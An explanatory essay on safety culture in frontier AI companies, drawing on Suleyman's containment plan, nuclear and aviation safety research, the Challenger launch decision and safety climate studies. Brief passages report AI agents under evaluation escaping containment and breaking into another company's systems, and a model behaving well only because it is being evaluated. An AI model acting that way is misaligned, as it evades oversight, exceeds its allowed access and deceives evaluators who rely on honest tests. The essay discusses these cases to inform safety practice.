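# Safety culture in AI companies and the work of regulators inside them

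## What is a self-critical safety culture, and why was it proposed as a way to contain AI?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a deadline or staying within a budget. The term came into use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and nuclear and aviation regulators have since adopted it. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued that AI companies need a similar culture, and made it one of ten steps in a plan for keeping AI under control. He wants this culture to be self-critical, meaning that people look for their own failures, report them, and change how they work as a result.

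The most relevant companies here are frontier developers, also called AI labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders know their approach to safety mostly from documents, mainly the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. It is hard to tell from such a document what happens when a test result looks odd the evening before a launch and the only person who could look into it wants to go home, because that depends on the company's culture.

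### What Suleyman means by containment

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Suleyman writes as an insider, having co-founded DeepMind in 2010, stayed on when Google bought it in 2014, and left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI, a chatbot company. He later became chief executive of Microsoft AI.

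Suleyman usually uses "containment" to mean a set of guardrails. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from his book, describes these as technical, social and legal, and in theory strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe. He thinks rogue malware or a pathogen might have to be contained more literally, in a sealed box.

He also wants regulation, but doubts that it can contain AI alone. Legislators write rules for the dangers they can foresee, and this takes years, while the technology changes from week to week. Laws also don't prevent accidents or remove the financial and strategic incentives that drive companies and states. So he combines measures that he considers insufficient individually, and pictures them as concentric circles that start close to the technology and widen out to society.

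The first five of the ten steps are technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme; audits of AI systems; the use of choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time; critics who help to build the technology; and businesses that pursue a purpose alongside profit. The other five are governments that understand, build and license the technology; alliances and treaties between states; a culture of sharing failures; popular movements that demand all of this; and coherence, so that the steps do not work against each other.

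### The eighth step

Suleyman and Bhaskar subtitle the culture step "Respectfully embracing failure". They complain that technology companies like to talk about embracing failure when a product doesn't sell, but are much less forthcoming about privacy breaches or safety faults. In their book, they propose that a company that meets any kind of risk or failure should first communicate it safely to the wider world. Prompt disclosure would let another laboratory with the same fault repair it before it does harm.

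The word "safely" matters because Suleyman and Bhaskar also call for restraint in the same step. They no longer want the free sharing of knowledge to be the default. They want scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath, and to pause before building and before publishing. A company should therefore publish its failures quickly but take longer to publish its discoveries. In AI, one report can contain both. An account of how a user got a model to explain how to make a pathogen can warn other developers, but it can also show other users how to do the same. Somebody has to decide who receives such a report, and in how much detail.

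A summary of the book on a 3M company blog compares this step to aviation, describing it as publicising failures, as the airline industry does, so that others quickly learn how to counteract them. The wording is the blog's, not Suleyman's. Aviation is an attractive model. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, by the psychologist James Reason (1997), reports that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 ranged from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million across the world's airlines, a 42-fold difference. Reason attributed most of this difference to safety culture by elimination, since airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to very similar standards. But he granted that national and company resources also play a part, so the figure is consistent with a large effect of culture but doesn't establish one.

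GZERO Media's *AI governance* reports Suleyman's view that effective regulation needs a culture of self-regulation, and regulators who understand what they regulate, as well as law. This is the news outlet's paraphrase and does not come from the book. In the book's step on governments, Suleyman and Bhaskar similarly argue that accountability requires deep understanding and that governments will have to "get their hands dirty" to acquire it. Together, these demands lead fairly directly to the idea of regulators and technologists working side by side in the laboratory and learning from each other.

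### Where safety culture comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body for nuclear power, has an advisory group on nuclear safety called INSAG. According to the IAEA (1998), INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl review meeting and expanded on it in 1988. INSAG then devoted a report to the concept, *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), also known as INSAG-4, which covers both organisations and the people who work in them.

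The agency, as quoted by Reason, defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. Reason criticized this as a "motherhood" statement that describes an ideal but not how to reach it.

His complaint connects to an older dispute over whether a culture is something an organisation *has* or something it *is*. In the first view, managers can change the culture by introducing new practices, while in the second it grows out of the beliefs of everyone who works there, and no manager can order a new one. Reason took the first view, relying on the anthropologist Geert Hofstede's finding that planned efforts rarely change adults' collective values but can change their collective practices.

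*Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter on aviation safety by a committee of the US National Academies, uses a scheme from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein that accommodates both views. The scheme divides culture into three layers. The surface layer consists of visible things such as dress codes, the layout of a headquarters, and who gets rewarded or punished. The middle layer consists of the values that an organisation professes in its mission statements and written policies. The deepest layer consists of assumptions so familiar that the people who hold them can hardly put them into words. Deeper layers are harder to change. A safety framework belongs to the middle layer, so a frontier developer could rewrite one in a week without changing a shared assumption among its engineers that launch dates do not move.

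Safety climate, which people often confuse with safety culture, is what staff say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety. It is the usual measurable stand-in for culture, but the National Academies committee warns that such surveys show culture only at the surface and at one moment. In one of the committee's examples, the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own staff in late 2023, and 37% replied. Officials took the answers as a sign that employees felt free to speak up. That may well be true of those who answered, but a survey is a poor way to learn about people who are afraid to answer it.

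Reason wanted a culture that managers could assemble from parts. He called the whole an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of whatever determines its safety, whether human, technical, organisational or environmental. It has four components:

- In a reporting culture, the people closest to the hazard are willing to report their own errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).
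- In a just culture, honest mistakes that people report go unpunished while recklessness does not, and everyone knows where the line runs.
- In a flexible culture, control passes in an emergency from the usual hierarchy to whoever on the spot knows the task best, and passes back afterwards.
- In a learning culture, the organisation has the competence to draw the right conclusions from its reports and the will to make major reforms when they call for them.

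### The chain from noticing to checking

The same sequence of five events underlies both Reason's components and Suleyman's eighth step. Someone notices a fault and reports it, someone with the power to act listens, the practice changes, and an outsider can check that it changed.

Suppose a frontier developer tests whether each new model will help with biological weapons, but the testing software has a bug. Whenever the model takes too long to answer, the software records a refusal, which makes the model look safer than it is.

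- Nobody notices, because the refusal rate has looked reassuring for six releases and people no longer open the logs. (Sociologists call the general pattern normalisation of deviance: a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing bad has yet followed.)
- Or an engineer does notice, but the launch is four days off and the bug is a friend's, so she keeps it to herself.
- Or she reports it, and her report joins three hundred others in a queue that belongs to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.
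- Or the manager reads it and has the test rerun by hand for this one model, which passes. The bug stays in the program, ready for the next model.
- Or the company repairs the program and announces the repair in a blog post. No outsider can see the code or the logs, so a real repair and a mere announcement look the same from the street.

If any link fails, the work done before it is wasted. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of faults would end in a repair that an outsider had confirmed. In practice the links aren't independent, because an engineer who has seen one report get no response is less likely to write another or to look for faults. Likewise, a link that works probably makes the others more likely to work.

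Reason's components cover the first four links fairly well but offer much less on the fifth, because he was writing about what happens inside an organisation. Suleyman's plan puts the outside check mainly under audits, his second step, and his own career suggests why it needs separate treatment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described a Google ethics board that he had spent two years helping to set up. Its nine independent members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. Even this limited board collapsed within a week of its announcement, in a public row over one member's past remarks. Reflecting on his ten years of trying to bring in outside oversight, Suleyman said that those with power naturally don't want it.

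### Early objections to the plan

Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* doubted that anyone could carry out its ten steps. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, called most if not all of them "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost, and noted that Suleyman himself admits the effort is close to impossible. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave* (2024), found many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They mainly criticised the Apollo programme for safety. They think that making AI safe across the world is more like ending poverty than putting a man on the moon, which was a daunting but well-defined problem.

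These criticisms apply to some parts of the culture step more than others. A company can set up a channel for reporting faults next month, without a treaty and at modest cost. But the book also calls for "real, gut-level buy-in from everyone involved in frontier technologies", a phrase Mitcham and Fuchs quote, and that does look unattainable. If Hofstede was right about values, nobody can create such buy-in by planning for it. Reason's version of safety culture requires less, and a frontier developer could at least start on it.

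The other early objection concerned Suleyman's own position. The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future* placed him among wealthy technologists who warn of danger while apparently expecting to make both the decisions and the profit. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin (2023) asked him whether he was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. Suleyman's book calls for ways of slowing down, but Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might, within 18 months, train a model at 10 to 100 times the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

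Suleyman said he did not think so. He argued that a training run of that size was not dangerous in itself, because the main threat to the nation-state was the spread of such power into many hands, and he did not expect a model to break out of control merely because someone had developed it. He also said the incentives to build these models were so strong that they would be just as likely to appear without him. Taking part gave him influence, because Inflection was one of seven companies that had just signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He said he would step back from particular capabilities, such as autonomy or a model's ability to improve itself, when the time came.

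The first of these arguments depends on a forecast. Elsewhere in the conversation, he put the danger of runaway models about a decade away, but said people in the field are "really bad" at such estimates. His competitors could all make the same argument from incentives. If each developer builds the model because it expects the others to build it anyway, they will all build it and fulfil one another's expectations. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours posted extracts from the conversation, similarly objected that only four or five companies were in the race, and that a chief executive who took the risk seriously would at least try to agree on a slower pace with the others before calling it hopeless. The same reader doubted that keeping a model's inner workings private does much to stop power from spreading when anyone can pay to use the model.

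Suleyman argued for limits on the free release of powerful models. Such limits would also hold back his competitors, and he conceded "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and hoped that other people would make the case too. The same conflict weakens his promise to step back before it is too late. To keep it, he would have to notice the danger and then act against his company's interests, and outsiders would need a way to find out whether he had.

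## How do organisations avoid accidents, how do they drift into them, and does this apply to AI?

Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether good habits can keep a dangerous technology safe for decades. Some studied organisations that had very few accidents and attributed this to the organisations' habits. Others studied accidents and concluded that certain technologies will eventually fail, whoever runs them. If advanced AI is such a technology, the culture that Suleyman wants could delay a disaster but couldn't rule one out.

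### Five habits of organisations that rarely fail

The optimistic research began with a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control organisation and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Karlene Roberts and her colleagues called these high-reliability organisations, because a mistake in any of them could kill many people and yet serious accidents were rare. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a summary of the book, which lists five habits:

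- Preoccupation with failure means treating a near miss as evidence that something is wrong. At one group of hospitals, staff report any unusual occurrence, and a risk specialist reviews each report and can ask the chief medical officer for an investigation.
- Reluctance to simplify means distrusting convenient labels. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had filed the damage to it as a "tile problem", a matter for maintenance, and people worried about it less. Weick and Sutcliffe recommend splitting up such categories and having people from varied backgrounds discuss what went wrong.
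- Sensitivity to operations means watching what is happening now rather than what the plan predicted. The crew on a carrier's deck keep their attention on the aircraft that are landing and taking off, and leave the larger strategy to others.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from surprises that nobody foresaw. An organisation might keep some resources uncommitted, and train people to do one another's jobs.
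- Deference to expertise means that the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do about it, whatever their rank. A junior pilot who sees the danger can overrule the captain. Reason's flexible culture is much the same idea.

Hospitals have tried to copy these habits, and one group reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The post's author found this hard to believe, and the definition does leave a lot of room for judgement. A serious safety event is a departure from the standard of care that reaches the patient and causes more than minor or minimal temporary harm, so the count depends on what the hospital regards as standard and on what its staff report.

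In the original research, Roberts and her colleagues chose organisations with good records and described what went on inside them. To show that the habits they found prevented accidents, someone would also have to look for organisations that had the same habits and suffered a disaster anyway. The LessWrong post makes a related complaint that *Managing the Unexpected* prescribes many changes to a company's culture without reporting that anyone had tried them successfully.

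### Accidents that culture cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is pessimistic about technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. When a system has both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster, even if every part works as its makers intended and everyone follows the rules. Perrow called such accidents normal because they result from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

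A small software fault can also spread into unrelated industries when many organisations depend on the same program. In 2024, a badly formatted update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

Perrow thought that culture could not solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so everyone has to follow the same drilled procedure under central control. Complexity produces situations that no procedure covers, so the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening. He doubted that one organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. High-reliability researchers reply that aircraft carrier crews do both by following the hierarchy in routine work and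 deferring to whoever knows best in an emergency.

The two sides also disagree about safeguards. Each new safeguard can interact with the rest of the system, so it may add more risk than it removes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past disasters, follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in taking a middle position. It argues that a safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. If they add it afterwards, it gradually stops matching the system. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

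The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations have had more discipline or more reason to avoid an accident. Sagan found a series of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that political pressure and bureaucratic self-interest also shape how the parts of an organisation behave, which compounds the danger. Still, none of the close calls started a nuclear war, and an optimist can count the same history as a success.

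### How the standard moved before the Challenger launch

Neither theory explains very well how an organisation full of experts comes to accept a danger it would once have rejected. The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up this question in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which introduced the concept of the normalisation of deviance.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints so that hot gas couldn't leak out while the fuel burned. Tests early in the programme pointed to a serious flaw in the joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol did not accept what the tests implied, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

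The shuttle flew anyway, and engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings. They documented this openly, but people at NASA and Thiokol took each safe return as confirmation that the joint could withstand the erosion. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Once eroded rings had held, some erosion became acceptable, and the next review started from that looser standard. The commission found that as the joint problems grew in number and severity, NASA played them down in briefings to management.

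The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, which nobody would knowingly accept, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96²⁴). The erosion was better evidence about the joint than the safe landings were.

Freezing weather was forecast for the launch on the morning of 28 January 1986. In a telephone conference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's propulsion experts attacked the engineers' data, which NASA officials later said "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

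At this point the burden of proof, which normally fell on the people who wanted to fly, shifted to the people who wanted to wait. They had to show that launching was unsafe, and they couldn't, partly because nobody had ever launched in such cold. The schedule had already slipped several times. Before the call, the engineers had persuaded Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, to recommend against flying. According to the Online Ethics Center, he changed his vote under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management. The engineers continued to object.

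The senior launch officials made the final decision without knowing about the 53-degree recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. William Lucas, who ran NASA's propulsion centre, said afterwards that the "reporting chain" had not required him to tell them. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, after hot gas destroyed the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster, and all seven astronauts died.

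The commission and Vaughan explain the decision differently. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that Lucas ran, the commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan found that competent people sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of reviews had given them reasons to believe it. She rejected the idea that managers had weighed the danger against the schedule and decided to take the risk.

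The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the problem was that a warning didn't reach the top of the hierarchy, a better reporting channel might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, reports of erosion had been passed up for years, and people had learned to read them as normal. New managers would have inherited the same files and probably drawn the same conclusion. Noticing and reporting, the first two steps from a fault to its repair, had worked at Thiokol, but listening had failed.

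### Four mechanisms, and the evidence for them in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues think frontier developers are drifting in the same way. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, illustrate them with Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for each in AI.

Production pressure, the pull of deadlines and competition against time spent on safety, is the easiest to find. A handful of developers compete with one another while the United States competes with China, and a safety test that could delay a release is a commercial problem. Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof has reversed, as it did at NASA. Their support for this is thin, because three of the four works they cite appeared between 2014 and 2018, too early to show how companies make launch decisions now. One of their recommendations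 suggests a better test. Many companies release a model in stages, first to a small group of users and then to larger ones. The model should move to the next stage only when someone shows that it is safe. If it moves unless someone shows that it is dangerous, the burden has reversed.

There is better evidence that past success gives false assurance. When a model passes its tests and no disaster follows its release, people treat this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests next time. Barkett and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. Earlier evaluations without an escape had not shown that the containment worked. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety in AI than it was at NASA, because successive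 shuttle flights used much the same booster, whereas each new AI model differs from the last and can usually do more.

Structural secrecy means that the division of labour and the hierarchy keep safety information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides it. Lucas and his reporting chain are a good example. For AI, Barkett and colleagues rely on the safety researchers who have left frontier developers and criticised them in public. But some of them could speak directly to the leadership. Jan Leike was head of alignment and an executive at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, so the other leaders presumably heard his concerns and decided against him, which looks more like production pressure than secrecy.

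Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide what the results mean, and the expertise needed to check this work builds up mostly inside the companies. This is true, but "erosion" is an odd word for it because frontier AI had hardly any independent oversight to begin with.

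The word "deviance" has a similar problem. NASA departed from a standard that its own engineers could have quoted. In a new technology, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, whatever the industry does becomes the standard, and drift is hard to measure without a fixed starting point. An earlier application of Vaughan's idea avoids this problem. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison passed on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that software vendors are normalising trust in the output of language models. Such trust would depart from an existing standard, because security engineers have long known not to rely on a component that may not follow its instructions.

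Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy can't prove the drift is happening, because the full record only becomes available after a disaster. Until then, the same facts also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They leave it to others to tell the two apart, and suggest going through the successive versions of each company's safety framework to see what prompted the changes. Changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning, while changes that follow a competitor's move would suggest normalisation.

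Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI failures are harder to see than worn seals. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but often nobody can tell whether a model's odd answer is a warning sign. AI developers also know more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and they employ safety teams and publish research on how their own products might go wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

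Their choice of cases is a more serious weakness, since all three ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues say that they picked them because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and that the cases show how the mechanisms work and "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and nuclear power. They take this to mean that drift is a general feature of organisations under competitive pressure. But if companies that run for decades without a serious accident also drift, finding the same mechanisms at an AI developer is little help in predicting a disaster. High-reliability research has a similar problem, because it selected organisations that had few accidents. Neither way of choosing cases can show how much the organisation affects the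 chance of an accident.

### The case against borrowing from other industries

Even if the older research were conclusive, it might not apply to AI. David Manheim lists the obstacles in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, which he presented in the forum post *Safety culture for AI is important*. He favours safety culture and thinks that most safety measures turn into box-ticking at companies where people don't care about safety, but he expects AI companies to find a safety culture unusually hard to build.

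Most safety cultures develop around routines, such as checklists and exercises, that deal with dangers people already face. Manheim thinks most AI risks don't suit such routines. They are rare or lie in the future, and they mostly threaten other people, whereas a pilot who skips a check also puts himself at risk. People in AI also disagree about what the risks are, so they have no shared danger to build routines around.

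Manheim's other reasons concern the people and the companies. AI's norms come partly from academia, where few researchers consider the harm their work might do, and partly from start-ups, which want to move fast. Companies don't hire people for their interest in safety culture, and cultures are hard to change once formed. Manheim also contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he says everyone understands that a safety problem stops everything. He is too generous to the older industries, as the 737 MAX shows. Since July 2026 it has also been harder to describe AI accidents as a matter for the future, but his point about routines has held up better.

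The LessWrong post on high-reliability organisations raises a similar worry for a different reason. Power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals do roughly the same thing over and over, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident soon, so staff get quick and clear feedback on whether their precautions work. AI researchers are building something new each time and may not learn for years that a precaution was useless. The author thinks designing new aircraft would be a closer comparison than the daily running of a carrier, but hadn't found research on it.

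A reader who replied to the post went further. He argued that checklists work in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well enough to know what belongs on the list. If a company imports expensive practices into a field where they don't fit, or where it can't simulate failures, they will become symbolic gestures. Staff will see that the gestures achieve nothing, and skipping safety procedures will become normal. On this argument, borrowed safety routines could cause the drift that Vaughan described. The reader did expect a few lessons to transfer. He thought reporting and just cultures, like those Reason described, were important, and he had learned from aviation accidents that crew members are often too timid to point out a captain's mistakes.

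Safety practices seem to slip even where people understand the danger well. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a reader described his wife's work in a high-containment laboratory that handled COVID and other viruses. Everyone needed about a month of safety training and an exam before they could enter. Yet people put off replacing the filters in their protective suits and worked through the night without proper sleep, apparently because nothing bad had happened so far. This is a second-hand anecdote about one laboratory, but if trained virologists relax around a virus that could infect them, programmers may relax sooner around a risk they have never seen.

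In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that AI alignment should borrow a principle from commercial aviation but not its numerical safety target. The principle is that the worse the possible failure, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. The target is a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work with such a target because they have data on past failures, know how components fail, and can assume that the aircraft will behave tomorrow much as it did today. None of this holds for the attempt to keep advanced AI aligned with human values. A model may also behave well because it is being evaluated, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than the evaluators think.

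A commenter on Manheim's post looked into the history of other industries and concluded that they adopted a safety mindset only after losses, usually of human life. If AI follows this pattern, the industry will develop a safety culture only after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues fear that this could be too late, because a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover, or be too obscure for investigators to learn from.

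### The case for borrowing, and what culture cannot do

Many people outside the AI safety community find this pessimism strange. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* calls it ahistorical to treat AI as an outlier, and recommends borrowing from how regulators certify aircraft and monitor the side effects of medicines. Kroll and colleagues argue at length against the idea that AI is an alien technology for which people must invent safety from scratch. They say disasters have mostly come from hazards that somebody knew about but the organisation failed to act on, and that organisations fail in the same ways whatever they make.

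One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. An AI developer that dislikes the result of a safety test can also adjust the test, and we can understand this danger without a theory of machine intelligence.

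People in software have already built a safety culture in one area, which counters the claim that they can't. Google and other large platforms use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget, which is the amount of failure that managers decide in advance to tolerate. If a service has to be available 99.9% of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once failures have used up the budget, engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the culture discourages this, and someone has to write a review afterwards.

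This is good evidence that a software company can agree to delay a launch for the sake of reliability, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Kroll and colleagues themselves point out that the discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid particular losses altogether. Outages are also frequent, easy to measure and bad for business, so a company gets the quick feedback that AI research lacks, according to the LessWrong post.

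The two sides of this debate are partly discussing different risks. Kroll and colleagues are concerned with harm from AI systems in use, such as a hospital program that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it judged need by past spending. They explicitly reject the question of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, which is what Manheim and the LessWrong writers worry about. The lessons of other industries may apply well to a medical chatbot and less well to a model that might deceive its evaluators.

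Kroll and colleagues agree with the reader who attacked imported checklists more than one might expect, since both are suspicious of ritual. Kroll and colleagues complain that people in computing treat a checklist as proof of safety rather than as a tool for finding and discussing risks. They also note that hardly anyone has tested whether the documents AI developers write about their models and data make the systems safer. In experiments on teams, even an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent is part of the procedure.

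Kroll and colleagues' main warning about safety culture is that it only determines which safety actions people can take without seeming unreasonable, although engineers tend to talk about it as if a company could install it like an operating system. A good culture lets the junior pilot overrule the captain, but somebody still has to do it, and the airline has to accept the cost of the delay. Thiokol's engineers were free to argue against a launch the night before it, and did, but they had no power to make their objection count.

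Kroll and colleagues therefore emphasise what an organisation decides beforehand. If NASA had agreed in the summer of 1985 not to launch a shuttle in colder weather than on any previous flight without new tests of the seals, the engineers would not have needed to win an argument that January night. NASA would have had to break its own rule to launch. A frontier developer can make the same kind of commitment by naming, before it trains a model, the test result that would stop the release, even if it has no idea how likely that result is.

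## Can safety culture be measured, and does it predict accidents?

Anyone with a thermometer could have checked whether NASA kept a rule against cold launches, but no instrument measures culture. Researchers instead survey and interview staff, watch them at work and read what the organisation writes about itself. Surveys have the most evidence behind them. Workplaces where staff think managers take safety seriously tend to have fewer injuries, but the link is modest and probably arises partly because injuries change what staff think.

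### How assessors study a culture

A safety survey gives staff a list of statements and asks how far they agree with each. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed one from American nuclear plants. The survey's statements covered topics such as whether workers were afraid to tell their supervisor about a mistake, and whether safety took priority over production goals. The average of the answers serves as a safety climate score. Surveys are cheap, and a researcher can use the same questions to compare many sites.

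Getting people to answer is harder. The safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first surveyed its staff in 2022, using a general questionnaire about organisational culture. According to the National Academies committee, some staff found it long and couldn't see what it had to do with their work, and only 30% replied. For the 2023 survey, researchers wrote more than 80 questions about safety and gave each person 20 of them at random, which took less than eight minutes on average. The response rate rose by seven percentage points, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets 70% or more in its own surveys.

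Interviews and focus groups can show why people answered as they did, and the FAA office held focus groups after its first survey. But an interviewer can talk to only a few people, and someone who distrusts an anonymous form is unlikely to be more candid in person.

On a site visit, inspectors can see what people do as well as hear what they say, though people may behave better when watched. In 2020 a government watchdog criticised the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on how to judge an airline's safety culture. The FAA decided that a full assessment, with surveys, workshops and interviews, would cost too much for routine use and require specialists. Instead, it added prompts to the inspectors' existing software for recording worrying behaviour. The National Academies committee thinks that this may be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture, but that no regulator could evaluate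 a culture through inspections alone.

Documents are the easiest evidence for an outsider to get, but they show only the values an organisation professes, the middle of Schein's three layers of culture.

Some assessors combine all this evidence by rating the organisation on a five-level scale: pathological, reactive, bureaucratic, proactive and generative. At a reactive company, managers blame individuals for failures and change procedures only after incidents. At a proactive one, people discuss near misses across the company and look for the organisational causes. The committee finds the scale useful for starting a discussion, but warns that it can't predict anything and that it treats an organisation as if it had a single culture. An AI company's security engineers and product managers may have different habits, which a single rating would hide.

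The committee also gives little weight to survey scores, repeating an earlier National Academies judgement that they are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change" and that surveys are mainly useful because they get managers and staff talking. That may be right for a manager who wants to improve a culture, but an outsider who wants to know which company is likely to have an accident needs scores that help predict one.

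### What the injury studies found

Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence of a link between safety climate and safety performance. An older NRC review reported that such evidence was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear plants, and that the field still needed reliable indicators.

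Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, then found a fairly consistent link. Sharon Clarke published the first in 2006. The second, *Workplace Safety* (2009) by Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, also covered personality, knowledge and motivation. The third was *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) by Beus, Payne and colleagues. The table shows the correlations they found between a workplace's safety climate and its accidents or injuries. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and −1 would mean a perfect link, with injuries falling as safety climate scores rise.

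| Meta-analysis | When the accidents happened | Number of results pooled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Before the survey | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | After the survey | 6 | −0.33 or −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Before and after, not separated | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Before the survey | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | After the survey | 11 | −0.24 |

(Beus and colleagues quote Clarke's second figure as −0.33, while Morrow and colleagues quote it as −0.35. She mixed individual workers' scores with group averages, which the others kept separate.) These correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the surveys, so the raw ones are slightly weaker.

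Christian and colleagues explain why a much stronger link is unlikely. In their model, the climate of a workplace affects what people know about safety and how much they care about it. These affect how people behave, which in turn affects whether they get hurt. Luck also affects the last step, since most unsafe acts injure nobody. Consistent with this, Morrow and colleagues report much higher correlations, from 0.43 to 0.61, between climate and workers' own accounts of their behaviour. Some of that difference may only reflect a tendency for people who rate their workplace well to rate their own behaviour well too.

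Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Morrow and colleagues calculate this way that safety climate may account for 5–15% of the differences between organisations' accident rates. If you picked two workplaces at random and bet that the one with the worse score had more injuries, you would win about 58% of the time with a correlation of −0.24 and about 63% with −0.39, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. These percentages assume that scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true. A regulator with a thousand factories and fifty inspectors should use that advantage to choose where to send them, but it is little help in deciding whether one particular company is safe.

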